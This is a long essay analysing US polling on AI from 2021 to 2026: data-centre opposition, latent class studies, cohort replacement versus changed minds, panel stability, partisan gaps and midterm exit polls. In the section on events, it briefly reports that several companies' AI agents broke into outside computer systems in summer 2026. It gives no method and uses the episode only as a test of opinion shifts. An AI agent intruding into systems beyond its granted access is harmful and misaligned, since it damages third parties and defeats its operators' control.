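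Opposition to data centres seems to be separate from pessimism about AI. Opposition rose by 12 points while the share of adults expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 2, a drop that could be due to chance. Heavy AI users were only 4 points less opposed than people who had not used AI in the past month, but 25 points less likely to expect AI to be bad for the country. Among heavy users, 60% opposed local data centres and 29% expected AI to be bad, so at least half of the opponents in this group did not expect AI to be bad.

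Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes the same distinction, calling fear of extinction and opposition to data centres "two distinct channels of opposition". The commentary overstates the agreement between the parties when it says that data centres hardly divide them. Majorities of both parties opposed data centres in Annenberg's summer survey, but Democrats were 15 points more opposed than Republicans.

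People of different ages and politics probably have different reasons for opposing data centres. In the spring, 53% of under-30s expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, compared with 25% of over-65s, many of whom were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect this (45% against 31%), and the gap was wider on harm to the environment (58% against 37% in the summer). *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy-policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 45% of graduates were at least very concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25% of people who had not finished high school. The gap between the parties in that poll was 13 points, smaller than for the other polluting industries it covered.

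This opposition is widespread, but less settled than people's general outlook on AI. The correlation between people's answers in Annenberg's two surveys was 0.55 on data centres and 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country. Opposition rose 12 points in four months, so it could presumably fall as well, perhaps if a company offers a town lower electricity bills.

### Do the same people hold all these worries?

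Latent profile analysis groups people by their whole pattern of answers rather than by traits such as age or party. This helps show whether the people who fear extinction also oppose data centres, which a table splitting answers by trait can't do. The groups are called "latent", or hidden, because researchers infer them from the answers. When the answers are categories such as "very concerned" rather than scores, the method is called latent class analysis.

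The model assumes that each group has its own chance of giving each answer. The share of people with a particular set of answers is then

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × P(answer 1 | group k) × P(answer 2 | group k) × …

where πₖ is the size of group k. Suppose 30% of people are "alarmed", with a 90% chance of worrying about jobs and an 80% chance of worrying about privacy. The other 70% are "relaxed", with chances of 30% and 20%. The share of all people who are alarmed and have both worries is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 21.6%. For the relaxed it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 4.2%. So a person with both worries has an 84% chance of being alarmed (21.6 out of 25.8), and by the same method a person who worries only about jobs has a 24% chance.

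The researchers know only people's answers, so a computer starts by guessing the size of each group and its members' chances of giving each answer. It then works out how likely each person is to belong to each group, uses that to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. The researchers run this with two groups, three groups and so on, and choose the number of groups that fits the answers best after a penalty for complexity.

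Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied latent class analysis to nine questions about AI that 5,255 members of Pew's random panel answered in 2024. They found four groups:

| Group | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% |

They then compared the groups' views on nine road safety issues, such as speeding and drunk driving. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered the dangers on local roads. The exception was whether AI drives better than humans, where trust in AI mattered more than concern. The pattern suggests that some of the worry about AI comes from people who see more danger in general. This fits the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set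 out in 1982. The theory holds that people's fears follow from their broader view of the world.

The orderly link with road safety also means that the four groups may not be distinct. Latent class analysis would still divide people into groups if their worry varied continuously from calm to alarmed. People also seem to differ in trust, but the groups may differ mainly in how worried they are. The Clearer Thinking survey is consistent with this, since people who worried about one of its 16 problems tended to worry about the rest.

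The number of groups is also uncertain. In *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, Rafe and Das (2026), two of the same researchers, analysed eight questions from the same Pew survey with a different method and found five groups. The two largest held 38% and 37% of people, and the smallest held 3%. When they repeated the analysis on 20 resampled versions of the data, they found four groups on average, because the smallest sometimes merged with others.

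The two large groups were more stable, and they differed in how their opinions were related. In one, people's demand for regulation was closely related to their confidence in the government and companies to regulate AI. In the other, these views were not closely connected, so an argument about whether regulators can be trusted might change opinions on rules in the first group but do little in the second. None of the eight questions was about extinction or data centres. The data-centre results from Annenberg are the best evidence that a single scale from calm to alarmed would miss part of the opposition to AI.

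## Did people change their minds, or did the population change?

Concern about AI can rise because people change their minds or because worried people replace unworried ones in the population. Every year old people die and young people become adults, so the adults of 2026 aren't quite the same people as the adults of 2021. The cause matters for a coalition because people who changed their minds in a few months might change them back just as fast. When one generation replaces another, opinion moves slowly, but it tends to keep moving the same way for decades.

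Nearly all of the rise in concern about AI since 2021 came from people changing their minds. It is much harder to tell how firmly they hold their new views, because pollsters rarely publish how the same people's answers about AI change from one survey to the next.

### Age, period and cohort effects

Sociologists sort changes in opinion into three kinds. An age effect comes with growing older, such as each generation becoming more cautious in its sixties. A period effect reaches people of all ages at about the same time, as a war or a financial crisis does. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, such as greater ease with computers among those who grew up using them.

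One survey series can't fully separate the three, because anyone who knows when a person was born and when the survey took place also knows the person's age:

age = survey year − birth year

Researchers therefore have "only two 'real' variables to estimate three effects", as the sociologist Stephen Vaisey wrote in his 2023 lecture slides, *Cohorts and Cultural Change*.

Pew Research Center's figures from 2021 show what this means in practice. That year 31% of under-30s and 43% of over-65s were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is 12 points across about 50 years of age, or 0.24 points per year. Perhaps people worry more as they get older, by 0.24 points a year, and nothing else is going on. Or perhaps ageing makes no difference, people born in each year are 0.24 points less worried than those born the year before, and events push everybody's concern up by 0.24 points a year. The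 two accounts look quite different, but as sums they are

0.24 × age

and

0.24 × survey year − 0.24 × birth year,

which always give the same number. They would match each other in every age group in every survey, so no amount of extra polling could decide between them.

Age and generational explanations lead to different forecasts. If people worry more as they get older, today's young adults will come to worry more and the national figure will hold steady. If the worry is particular to today's older generations, the figure will fall as they die, unless events keep raising it.

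Researchers have written a great deal about this problem but agree little on how to handle it, according to *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship 2019). They usually add an assumption. One popular model, which Vaisey sets out, treats age as a smooth curve and the effects of particular years and cohorts as random variation around it. This produces an answer, but the assumption, not the data, determines how the straight-line part of a trend is divided among age, year and cohort.

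Sudden jumps are much easier to interpret than steady trends. Concern about AI rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, which is too fast for aging or turnover in the adult population to explain. The rise must be a period effect, meaning that people changed their minds.

### How a population changes its mind without anyone doing so

The standard account of replacement is Ryder (1985), *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, a reprint of a 1965 article by the demographer Norman Ryder. He started from the idea that societies outlive their members because new people keep arriving, a process he called "demographic metabolism". He thought people become less flexible once their attitudes have formed, while new cohorts come to the same institutions and arguments fresh, at a different moment in history, and form different attitudes. So each year's arrivals threaten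 a society's stability but also give it a chance to change.

American views on communist books changed mostly because the population did. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 42% of Americans in 1972 wanted public libraries to ban such books, including 55% of people born before 1928 and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only about a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, yet opinion within each of these birth cohorts had hardly moved. The figures come from the General Social Survey, which the University of Chicago has run every year or two since 1972 and which supplies most of the evidence on this subject. A fall of about 17 points in 47 years is less than 2 points over the period that Pew's AI series covers, and the age gap on communist books was 30 points at the start, compared with 12 for concern about AI.

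In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple way to split a trend into replacement and change within cohorts. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied it to 39,772 interviews from 1973 to 2018. The researcher fits one regression to all the surveys together:

opinion = a + b₁ × survey year + b₂ × birth year

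Here b₁ is the yearly change among people born at the same time, and b₂ is the difference between people born one year apart. The two parts of the trend are then

change within cohorts = b₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)

replacement = b₂ × (average birth year in the last survey − average birth year in the first)

Firebaugh's method works around the age-period-cohort problem without fully solving it. Its first part combines the effects of ageing and events, since both happen to people while they are alive. It can therefore show whether living people changed their minds, but not how much ageing and events each contributed.

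On same-sex relationships, they did. Kranjac and Wagmiller review earlier studies and conclude that change within cohorts mattered much more than replacement, across age, sex, region, education and religion. Downey, in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, used a different model to estimate the sizes. Of a change of about 46 points since 1987, changed minds alone would have produced about 29 and generational replacement alone about 12. (The two don't add up to 46 because his model works on a logistic scale, on which percentage points don't simply add.)

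### Splitting the rise in concern about AI

Simple arithmetic is enough to answer the same question about AI. Of every 100 adults in November 2021, 37 were more concerned than excited. We assume that by June 2026, 5.7 of the 100 had died and 7.7 people had turned 18. These assumptions, which are not official counts, correspond to a little over 3 million deaths and a little over 4 million eighteenth birthdays a year in a population of about 260 million adults.

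Most of those who died were old, so if 43% of them were worried, the rate among over-65s, their deaths remove about 2.5 worried people. If 31% of the new adults are worried, the rate among under-30s, they add about 2.4. That leaves 36.9 worried people out of 102, or 36.2%. Concern would therefore have fallen by 0.8 points if nobody had changed their mind and new adults had thought like the young adults of 2021.

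By 2026, 55% of under-30s were worried. At that rate, new adults add 4.2 worried people, bringing the total to 38.8 out of 102, or 38%. Replacement therefore adds 1 point to concern. The actual rise was 15 points, so concern among people who were already adults in 2021 must have risen from about 37% to about 52%.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Even under the impossible assumption that everyone who died was unworried about AI and every new adult was worried, concern would have risen only to 44%, an increase less than half as large as the actual one. The calculation leaves out immigrants, but if 3% of today's adults arrived after 2021, their level of concern would have to differ from everyone else's by more than 30 points to shift the national figure by 1 point.

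Pew's age bands also make it possible to follow each cohort roughly as it gets older. People aged 50 to 64 in 2021 were about 55 to 69 in 2026, so two-thirds of them were still in the 50 to 64 band and a third had moved into the oldest one. If concern is the same throughout each band, the figures come out like this:

| Age in 2021 | Age in 2026 | More concerned, 2021 (%) | More concerned, 2026 (%, estimated) | Change |
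|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 23–34 | 31 | 53 | +22 |
| 30–49 | 35–54 | 34 | 50 | +16 |
| 50–64 | 55–69 | 41 | 51 | +10 |
| 65 and over | 70 and over | 43 | 59 | +16 |

Every cohort moved, and the people who were youngest in 2021 moved about twice as far as those who were 50 to 64. If opinion had changed the way it did on the communist books, the last column would be close to zero.

Firebaugh's method gives much the same split. From the 2021 figures, b₂ is about −0.24, negative because later-born people were less worried. On the assumptions above, the average adult's birth year moved forward by about four years. Multiplying the two gives a replacement effect of about −1 point, close to the −0.8 from counting people, and leaves 16 points of change within cohorts. The method works less well for AI than for older issues because it assumes that all cohorts move together and at a steady pace,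 and they did neither.

Some of the change within cohorts could be due to ageing, since their members were nearly five years older in 2026 than in 2021. But even if ageing explained the whole gap between young and old in 2021, it would have added only about 1 point (4.6 years × 0.24 points per year). That leaves 13 points or more for events, meaning everything that happened to AI and to the people living with it.

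A second series, from Research!America, shows the same pattern. The share of Americans choosing AI's risks over its benefits rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, and it rose in every age group, as one would expect from a period effect. But not all of the increase came from people changing their minds. The share choosing the benefits fell by about 9 points, and the share who weren't sure fell by nearly as much, so many people seem to have had no view of AI in 2020 and formed one since.

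### What replacement will do next

The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones matters more for the future of concern about AI than for its past. In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, a study of 42 questions from the General Social Survey, the sociologist James Davis compared this slow succession to climate and people's changes of mind to weather. Concern about AI has so far shifted a lot as people changed their minds. A durable coalition would benefit if younger cohorts were more worried than the ones they replace, or at least no less worried.

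In 2024, concern stood at 39% among under-30s and 59% among over-65s, so the replacement of older people by younger ones was pushing overall concern down. If those views had stayed fixed, the same calculation gives a fall of about 1.4 points every five years. The decline would have taken a long time to matter, but campaigners would have been working against it indefinitely.

By 2026 this drag had almost disappeared. If new adults are as worried as today's under-30s (55%), their replacing over-65s (59%) would lower the total by 0.2 points over the next five years. By 2046 most of today's over-65s will have died, but the total will still be about 53% if everyone else keeps their current view, new adults are as worried as today's under-30s, and the age structure changes little.

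This forecast depends on a guess about how worried today's children will be as adults. The guess is uncertain, since the figure for under-30s rose by 16 points in just two years. But generations replace each other slowly, so even a fairly bad guess would not change the forecast much. If today's children grow up 10 points less worried than today's young adults, the 2046 figure will be about 3 points lower. Concern about AI is more likely to fall because people who are worried now stop worrying.

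### Do changed minds stay changed?

People can answer the same question differently at different times without having changed their minds. The political scientist Philip Converse made this point in 1964, using a survey that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people switched sides between interviews. Yet their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually revising their opinions, the 1956 answers should have been a worse guide to 1960 than to 1958. Converse concluded that a minority held real and stable views, while most of the rest had no opinion and were answering more or less at random.

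Sociologists have since turned the pattern Converse noticed into a test. It is at the centre of a debate between two accounts of how people hold opinions. Under active updating, people revise their views in response to what happens around them, and the revised view becomes their new starting point. Under settled dispositions, people form a lasting tendency early in life, and events push them off it only for a while. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, write the two as

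active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = fixed baseline + temporary influences

The debate matters for Ryder's theory because if most adults have settled dispositions, public opinion can change for good only through replacement. *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?* (Vaisey and Lizardo 2016) tested this with repeated samples, on the reasoning that most change over time should consist of period effects if people take their views from their current surroundings, and of cohort effects if they acquire them early. Across a range of questions in the General Social Survey, cohort effects outweighed period effects.

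Repeated samples contain different people each time, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. For that, researchers need a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, with at least three rounds. Suppose a woman says yes in the first interview and no in the second. She may have changed her mind, or one of the answers may have been a mistake or reflected a passing mood. The third interview helps to tell these apart. If she changed her mind, she should say no again. If she was only wavering around a baseline, she is as likely to go back to yes as to stay at no.

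In one example from Kiley and Vaisey, 2,259 people were asked in three interviews whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first interview and the second, 257 changed their answer. If all of them had been wavering, about 129 would have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This estimate is a little too low, because about half of the people who truly changed are already among the 129. Allowing for that still gives only about 37 people, or 1.6%.

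They ran a formal version of the test on 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of these items showed no sign of active updating. On most of the others, by their count, less than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and on no item did more than 5% do so. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a different statistical model, treating each question in each of three panels as a separate case. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and active updating in 16%. In the rest, neither clearly fitted better.

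These results suggest that when people's opinions change, they usually drift back to where they began. If that holds for AI, the worry of the past few years will probably fade, but there are two good reasons to doubt that AI follows this pattern.

The test is poor at spotting a change that affects everybody, because it checks whether people whose views shift relative to other people's stay shifted. If some event made everyone a little more worried permanently, their relative positions wouldn't change, and the test would indicate settled dispositions. Support for legalising marijuana may be a case of this. Kiley and Vaisey found weak evidence of updating on the question and put the change down mostly to cohort replacement. But Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, report that support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in under ten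 years. Even if every new adult had been in favour and everyone who died had been against, replacement could have supplied only about 15 of those 25 points, so many living people must have changed their minds.

AI also looks like the exceptions the researchers identified. The questions with the most lasting change included confidence in the White House, confidence in banks, and people's belief that they could find a good job. The survey's wording stayed the same, but what it referred to changed when the country elected a new president and went through a financial crisis. The meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed at least as much. In 2021 the phrase would have made many Americans think of voice assistants or science fiction, but by 2026 it meant chatbots that they or their children used. All six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey suggest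 happened because the issue was so prominent. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that durable changes of mind are rare and seem to be "confined to major public events". The arrival of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 could well count as one.

Pew's series offers a rough check, because if people's dispositions were settled, concern should have fallen back after the jump of 2023. By 2026 the national figure hadn't fallen. Among people aged 50 to 64, however, concern rose from 43% in 2022 to 59% in 2023 and then fell to 47%, losing about three-quarters of the rise in three years. (Some people entered and left the age band in that time, but following the same people gives a similar figure of about 49%.) The rise has lasted among over-65s and people aged 30 to 49, and concern has kept rising among under-30s. It seems that one age group has largely returned to its old view of AI while the others have adopted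 a new one.

Young adults are also the people whose new views have the best chance of lasting. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found any updating, 22 showed a clear difference by age, and on most of those young people updated more. On some, such as whether people can be trusted, there was no sign of updating after age 30. This fits Ryder's theory that opinions are easily changed in early adulthood and then settle. If views of AI follow the same pattern, people now in their twenties will carry their worry into middle age. But most questions did not show this pattern, and only surveys from the 2030s will show whether views of AI do.

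### Asking the same people twice

Most published polls on AI can't show whether individuals changed their minds. The Quinnipiac University Poll calls new people each time. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it has probably asked some of the same people its AI question more than once, but its published figures are totals for each survey and don't track individuals' answers. If 52% are worried in two successive surveys, they could be the same people both times, or large, equal numbers of people could have switched in each direction.

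The Annenberg surveys of 2026 are an exception, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center went back in the summer to 93% of the people it had interviewed in the spring. When the same people are interviewed twice, an unusual sample is unusual in the same way both times, so the error largely cancels out. This reduces the margin of error on a four-month change from about 5 points to under 4. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, well within that margin. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, just inside it.

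Individuals' answers changed a good deal more than these small national changes. Their spring and summer answers on AI's impact had a correlation of 0.64. Suppose the question had only asked whether people expected a negative impact, and 40% said yes each time. With the same correlation, about 17% of people would have changed their answer between the two interviews, roughly half of them in each direction. Questions with fewer answer options usually give lower correlations, so the real number of switchers is probably higher.

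People's answers were more consistent than Converse's picture of people answering at random would suggest. Annenberg also asked a factual question, how often people had used AI in the past month, and the correlation there was 0.66. So people's opinions of AI were almost as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour. Some of the switching on both questions will have been real, since habits and views can change in four months, and some will have been careless answering. AI isn't unusual in this respect. Kevin Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, covers 544 questions from ten panel studies and finds that people's attitudes are stable on average over the long term, though their answers often vary a lot from one interview to the next.

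With only two rounds, nobody can say which of Annenberg's switchers have really changed their minds. A third round would help most by testing opposition to local data centres, because it rose by 12 points between the first two. Opposition should fall back towards its spring level if the rise was a passing reaction, and stay up if people have updated their views.

Even a third round would leave something unsettled. Keskintürk and colleagues point out that the average change in a panel is the product of three things:

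average change = share of people who changed × how far they moved × net direction

The same average change can come from many people shifting a little or a few people shifting a lot. In the marijuana example, many people may have warmed slightly to legalisation or a few may have reversed their position, and the data fit both explanations about equally well. The same uncertainty applies to AI. Between 2021 and 2026 the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%, and the share who felt both equally fell from 45% to 37%. If many people moved straight from excitement to concern, as few as 17% of adults may have changed their answer. If nobody moved more than one step, from excited to ambivalent or from ambivalent to concerned, at least 26% did. The difference matters to a campaign because someone who has reversed their view of AI has probably thought about it,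 whereas someone who was already half worried may have needed only a small push and might need only a small one to go back.

### What events do to concern

If events rather than population change drive concern about AI, a dramatic event should move it. The summer of 2026 provided a test, when several companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the break-ins, and the answers barely changed. In March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and at the end of September, 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. If the September sample was about as large as the one in March, the margin of error on the difference is between 4 and 5 points, so the break-ins could have raised the share expecting more harm by at most 2 or 3 points.

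This doesn't show that the break-ins had no effect. The question is about daily life, and an agent hacking a software company has little effect on most people's daily lives. An effect would be more likely to appear in answers to Quinnipiac's question about AI threatening human survival, but that question had no earlier reading, so nobody can tell whether the 73% who were concerned in September had been just as concerned in March. Other events in those six months may also have made people more cheerful about AI. Pew's latest reading is from late June, too early to help.

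Still, concern rose much more after ChatGPT's release, by 14 points in less than eight months, and three years later that rise hasn't reversed. One reason for the difference may be that fewer people were left to persuade by 2026. Another may be that people encountered ChatGPT at work, at school and at home, while most of them only read about the break-ins. The Annenberg panel fits the second explanation. Over four months, its members' opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose by 12 points, while their view of AI's effect on the country as a whole hardly changed. Two or three cases are not many to generalise from, but so far Americans have changed their minds about AI when it came close to their own lives.

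## Is concern about AI becoming partisan, and does it move votes?

In the United States, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI until 2025, but Democrats are now more worried. A party can give worried people candidates, money and a reason to vote, but it can also put off people who dislike the party. Pew Research Center has reported results by party every time it has asked about AI in daily life, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

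| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

Concern about AI rose about equally in both parties after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023 it went up 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the existing gap barely changed. Over the next three years the gap swung by 20 points, half because Democrats became more worried and half because Republicans became less worried.

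Nearly all the Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned about AI now feel equally concerned and excited. The share who felt both equally rose from 31% in 2023 to 40% in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned went from 9% to 10%.

The partisan gap in expectations about jobs also reversed, but only Democrats' views changed much. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so.

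Other polls from 2026 show a much wider gap than Pew's. Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks very serious. Against these stands the University of Wisconsin survey, which found almost no difference in perceived risk between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, published it in June 2026, but the interviews date from October 2025. Put in order of fieldwork, the results conflict less:

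| Survey | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Very concerned | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56 | 49 | 7 |
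| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |

The gap between the parties appeared in all three 2026 surveys but in neither 2025 survey, so timing explains part of it. Timing can't explain all of it, because Pew's gap widened by only about 6 points in that year. The rest probably comes from wording. Quinnipiac's and YouGov's figures count only people who chose the strongest answer, and Republicans tend to choose the one just below it. Half of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat concerned". Including them gives 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, which halves the gap. Most Republicans are still worried about AI, but fewer are worried enough to be worth a campaigner's time.

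### How a party's leaders can sort its voters

Partisan sorting occurs when the people who hold a view end up mostly in one party. This can happen because voters adopt their party's view or because they move to the party that shares theirs. Political scientists have generally found the first more common, since most people care more about their party than about any single policy.

The best-known account of how voters pick up views from leaders is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a political message has to reach a person before it can have any effect, and the person then has to accept it:

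chance of changing = chance of hearing the message × chance of accepting it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conservative who follows politics closely has an 80% chance of hearing President Trump defend AI and a 50% chance of agreeing after hearing him. That person has a 40% chance of changing their mind. A conservative who avoids the news might have a 70% chance of agreeing but only a 10% chance of hearing the argument, which gives 7%. An attentive liberal hears as much as the attentive conservative but accepts almost none of it. Attentive voters on both sides move the same way when leaders of both parties agree, and they are the first to move apart when leaders divide.

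AI has roughly followed this pattern. Since 2023, concern has risen sharply among liberal Democrats and fallen among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed. People with strong views tend to follow the news more, though ideology isn't the same as attention to politics.

The timing also suggests a political cause, at least for Democrats. Their concern was the same in 2023 and 2024, then rose 10 points after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Voters can respond to a leader they dislike by taking the opposite view. Republican concern had begun to fall before he returned, from 59% to 55%, although a drop that small could be partly chance. A nonpolitical cause, such as better chatbots or more layoffs, should have moved both parties in the same direction, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

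Trust in regulators also divides by party. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Few respondents can have compared American and European AI law, so they were more likely judging who was in charge.

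### Which leaders want limits

Zaller's model requires leaders to send clear and opposing signals, and on AI only some of the signals are clear. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reports. But his party was divided from the start of his term. In 2025, Republican populists were at odds with the party's allies in Silicon Valley, and 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop states from making their own AI rules (Tech Brew, 2025).

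Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Data centres are therefore the best test of whether voters follow their leaders, and Republican voters didn't follow Trump, the industry's most prominent defender. He said in August that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data centre, according to Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026). Yet Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who thought data centres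 mostly bad for the environment rose from 31% in January to 47% in August. Among Democrats it rose from 50% to 62%, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 19 points to 15.

Several Republican politicians then followed their voters. Texas governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin note in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a campaign group found the state still issuing some. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centres.

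Pressure over data centers also crossed party lines. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that in Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a data center moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft. He then supported one and won the governorship.

Leaders probably have the most influence over opinions that people can't check for themselves. Voters may rely on their party to decide whether AI in general is more worrying than exciting, because the question is vague. They can judge a noisy building nearby or a higher electricity bill without guidance from the president.

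Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it, which is weaker support than partisans usually give their own side. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports a poll by *The New York Times* and Siena University in which likely voters in September trusted Republicans over Democrats on data centres by 42% to 40%, effectively a tie.

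### A warning about backlash

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues expect the parties to move further apart on AI. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada for a paper in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, summarised by Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. They asked people what effects they expected AI to have, such as higher or lower prices, better or worse products, and more or fewer jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then grouped people by their whole set of answers using latent class analysis, the method that Rafe and colleagues applied to Pew's data.

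People fell into four groups. At one end, they expected AI to help workers do their jobs and to lower prices for consumers. At the other, they expected companies to replace workers to save money, and consumers to be worse off too. People who felt threatened favoured policies that would delay or prevent job losses, including heavy regulation and bans on some uses. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt through retraining, education and financial support.

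These beliefs already line up with people's political preferences, and the researchers conclude that "political entrepreneurs", politicians who look for new issues to champion, could easily exploit the divide. Dolan doesn't report how large the groups are or how closely each one matches a party, so it is hard to judge how serious the warning is. Because the four groups come from a single survey, the study also can't show whether people took their view of AI from their party or chose their party because of that view. It does identify a disagreement that doesn't show up in general questions about concern. Two people who are equally worried about jobs may vote for different candidates if one wants to ban automation and the other wants money for retraining.

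In November 2025, The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* urged Democrats to use AI as a wedge issue, one that splits the other party's voters. It cited that month's state elections. In Georgia, Democrats won 60% of the vote against two Republican members of the state's utility regulator after attacking "sweetheart deals" for technology companies. In Virginia, a Democrat won a seat in the state legislature by campaigning almost entirely on data centres.

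### How high AI ranks among voters' priorities

A wedge issue works only if voters care about it more than they care about their party. In *The Argument*'s poll, finished in early June, 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Jain's figures imply that the share was about 7% among voters who thought extinction from AI likely (2 out of 27) and between 5% and 6% among everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could account for a gap this small. Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem barely more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

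The poll also found that, in most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The two exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's magazine describes as already the most exposed to AI. That supports his view that the issue becomes more powerful as people encounter it in their own lives. Voters also said they would back far-reaching measures, such as a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, if AI did cause widespread harm. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, cautions that people haven't fully thought through what these policies would involve, and that support for a basic income depends on whether they imagine $15,000 or $50,000.

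Five months later, on 3 November, the midterm elections seemed to show something very different. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report. That makes 56%, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports more than half. (The American networks have long shared a single exit poll, so these may be the same interviews.)

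Most of the gap between 6% and 56% comes from how the questions were asked. *The Argument* made voters choose two issues from all of politics. The exit poll asked how much one named issue mattered, and voters could give the same answer for any number of other issues. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so 56% is unremarkable by comparison. When voters had to pick their single most important issue from a list, the economy came first, followed by the state of democracy.

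The exit poll question was also about data centres rather than extinction, and voters who called them crucial were probably thinking of electricity bills far more often than of superintelligence. In September, 18% of the likely voters in the Siena poll gave distrust or dislike of AI as their main concern about data centres, while 32% named water or the environment. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, who answered in their own words, even fewer (13%) expressed distrust of AI or the industry, while 28% objected to the environmental damage, 15% to the effect on their quality of life and 10% to utility costs. The survey's researchers explain these results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

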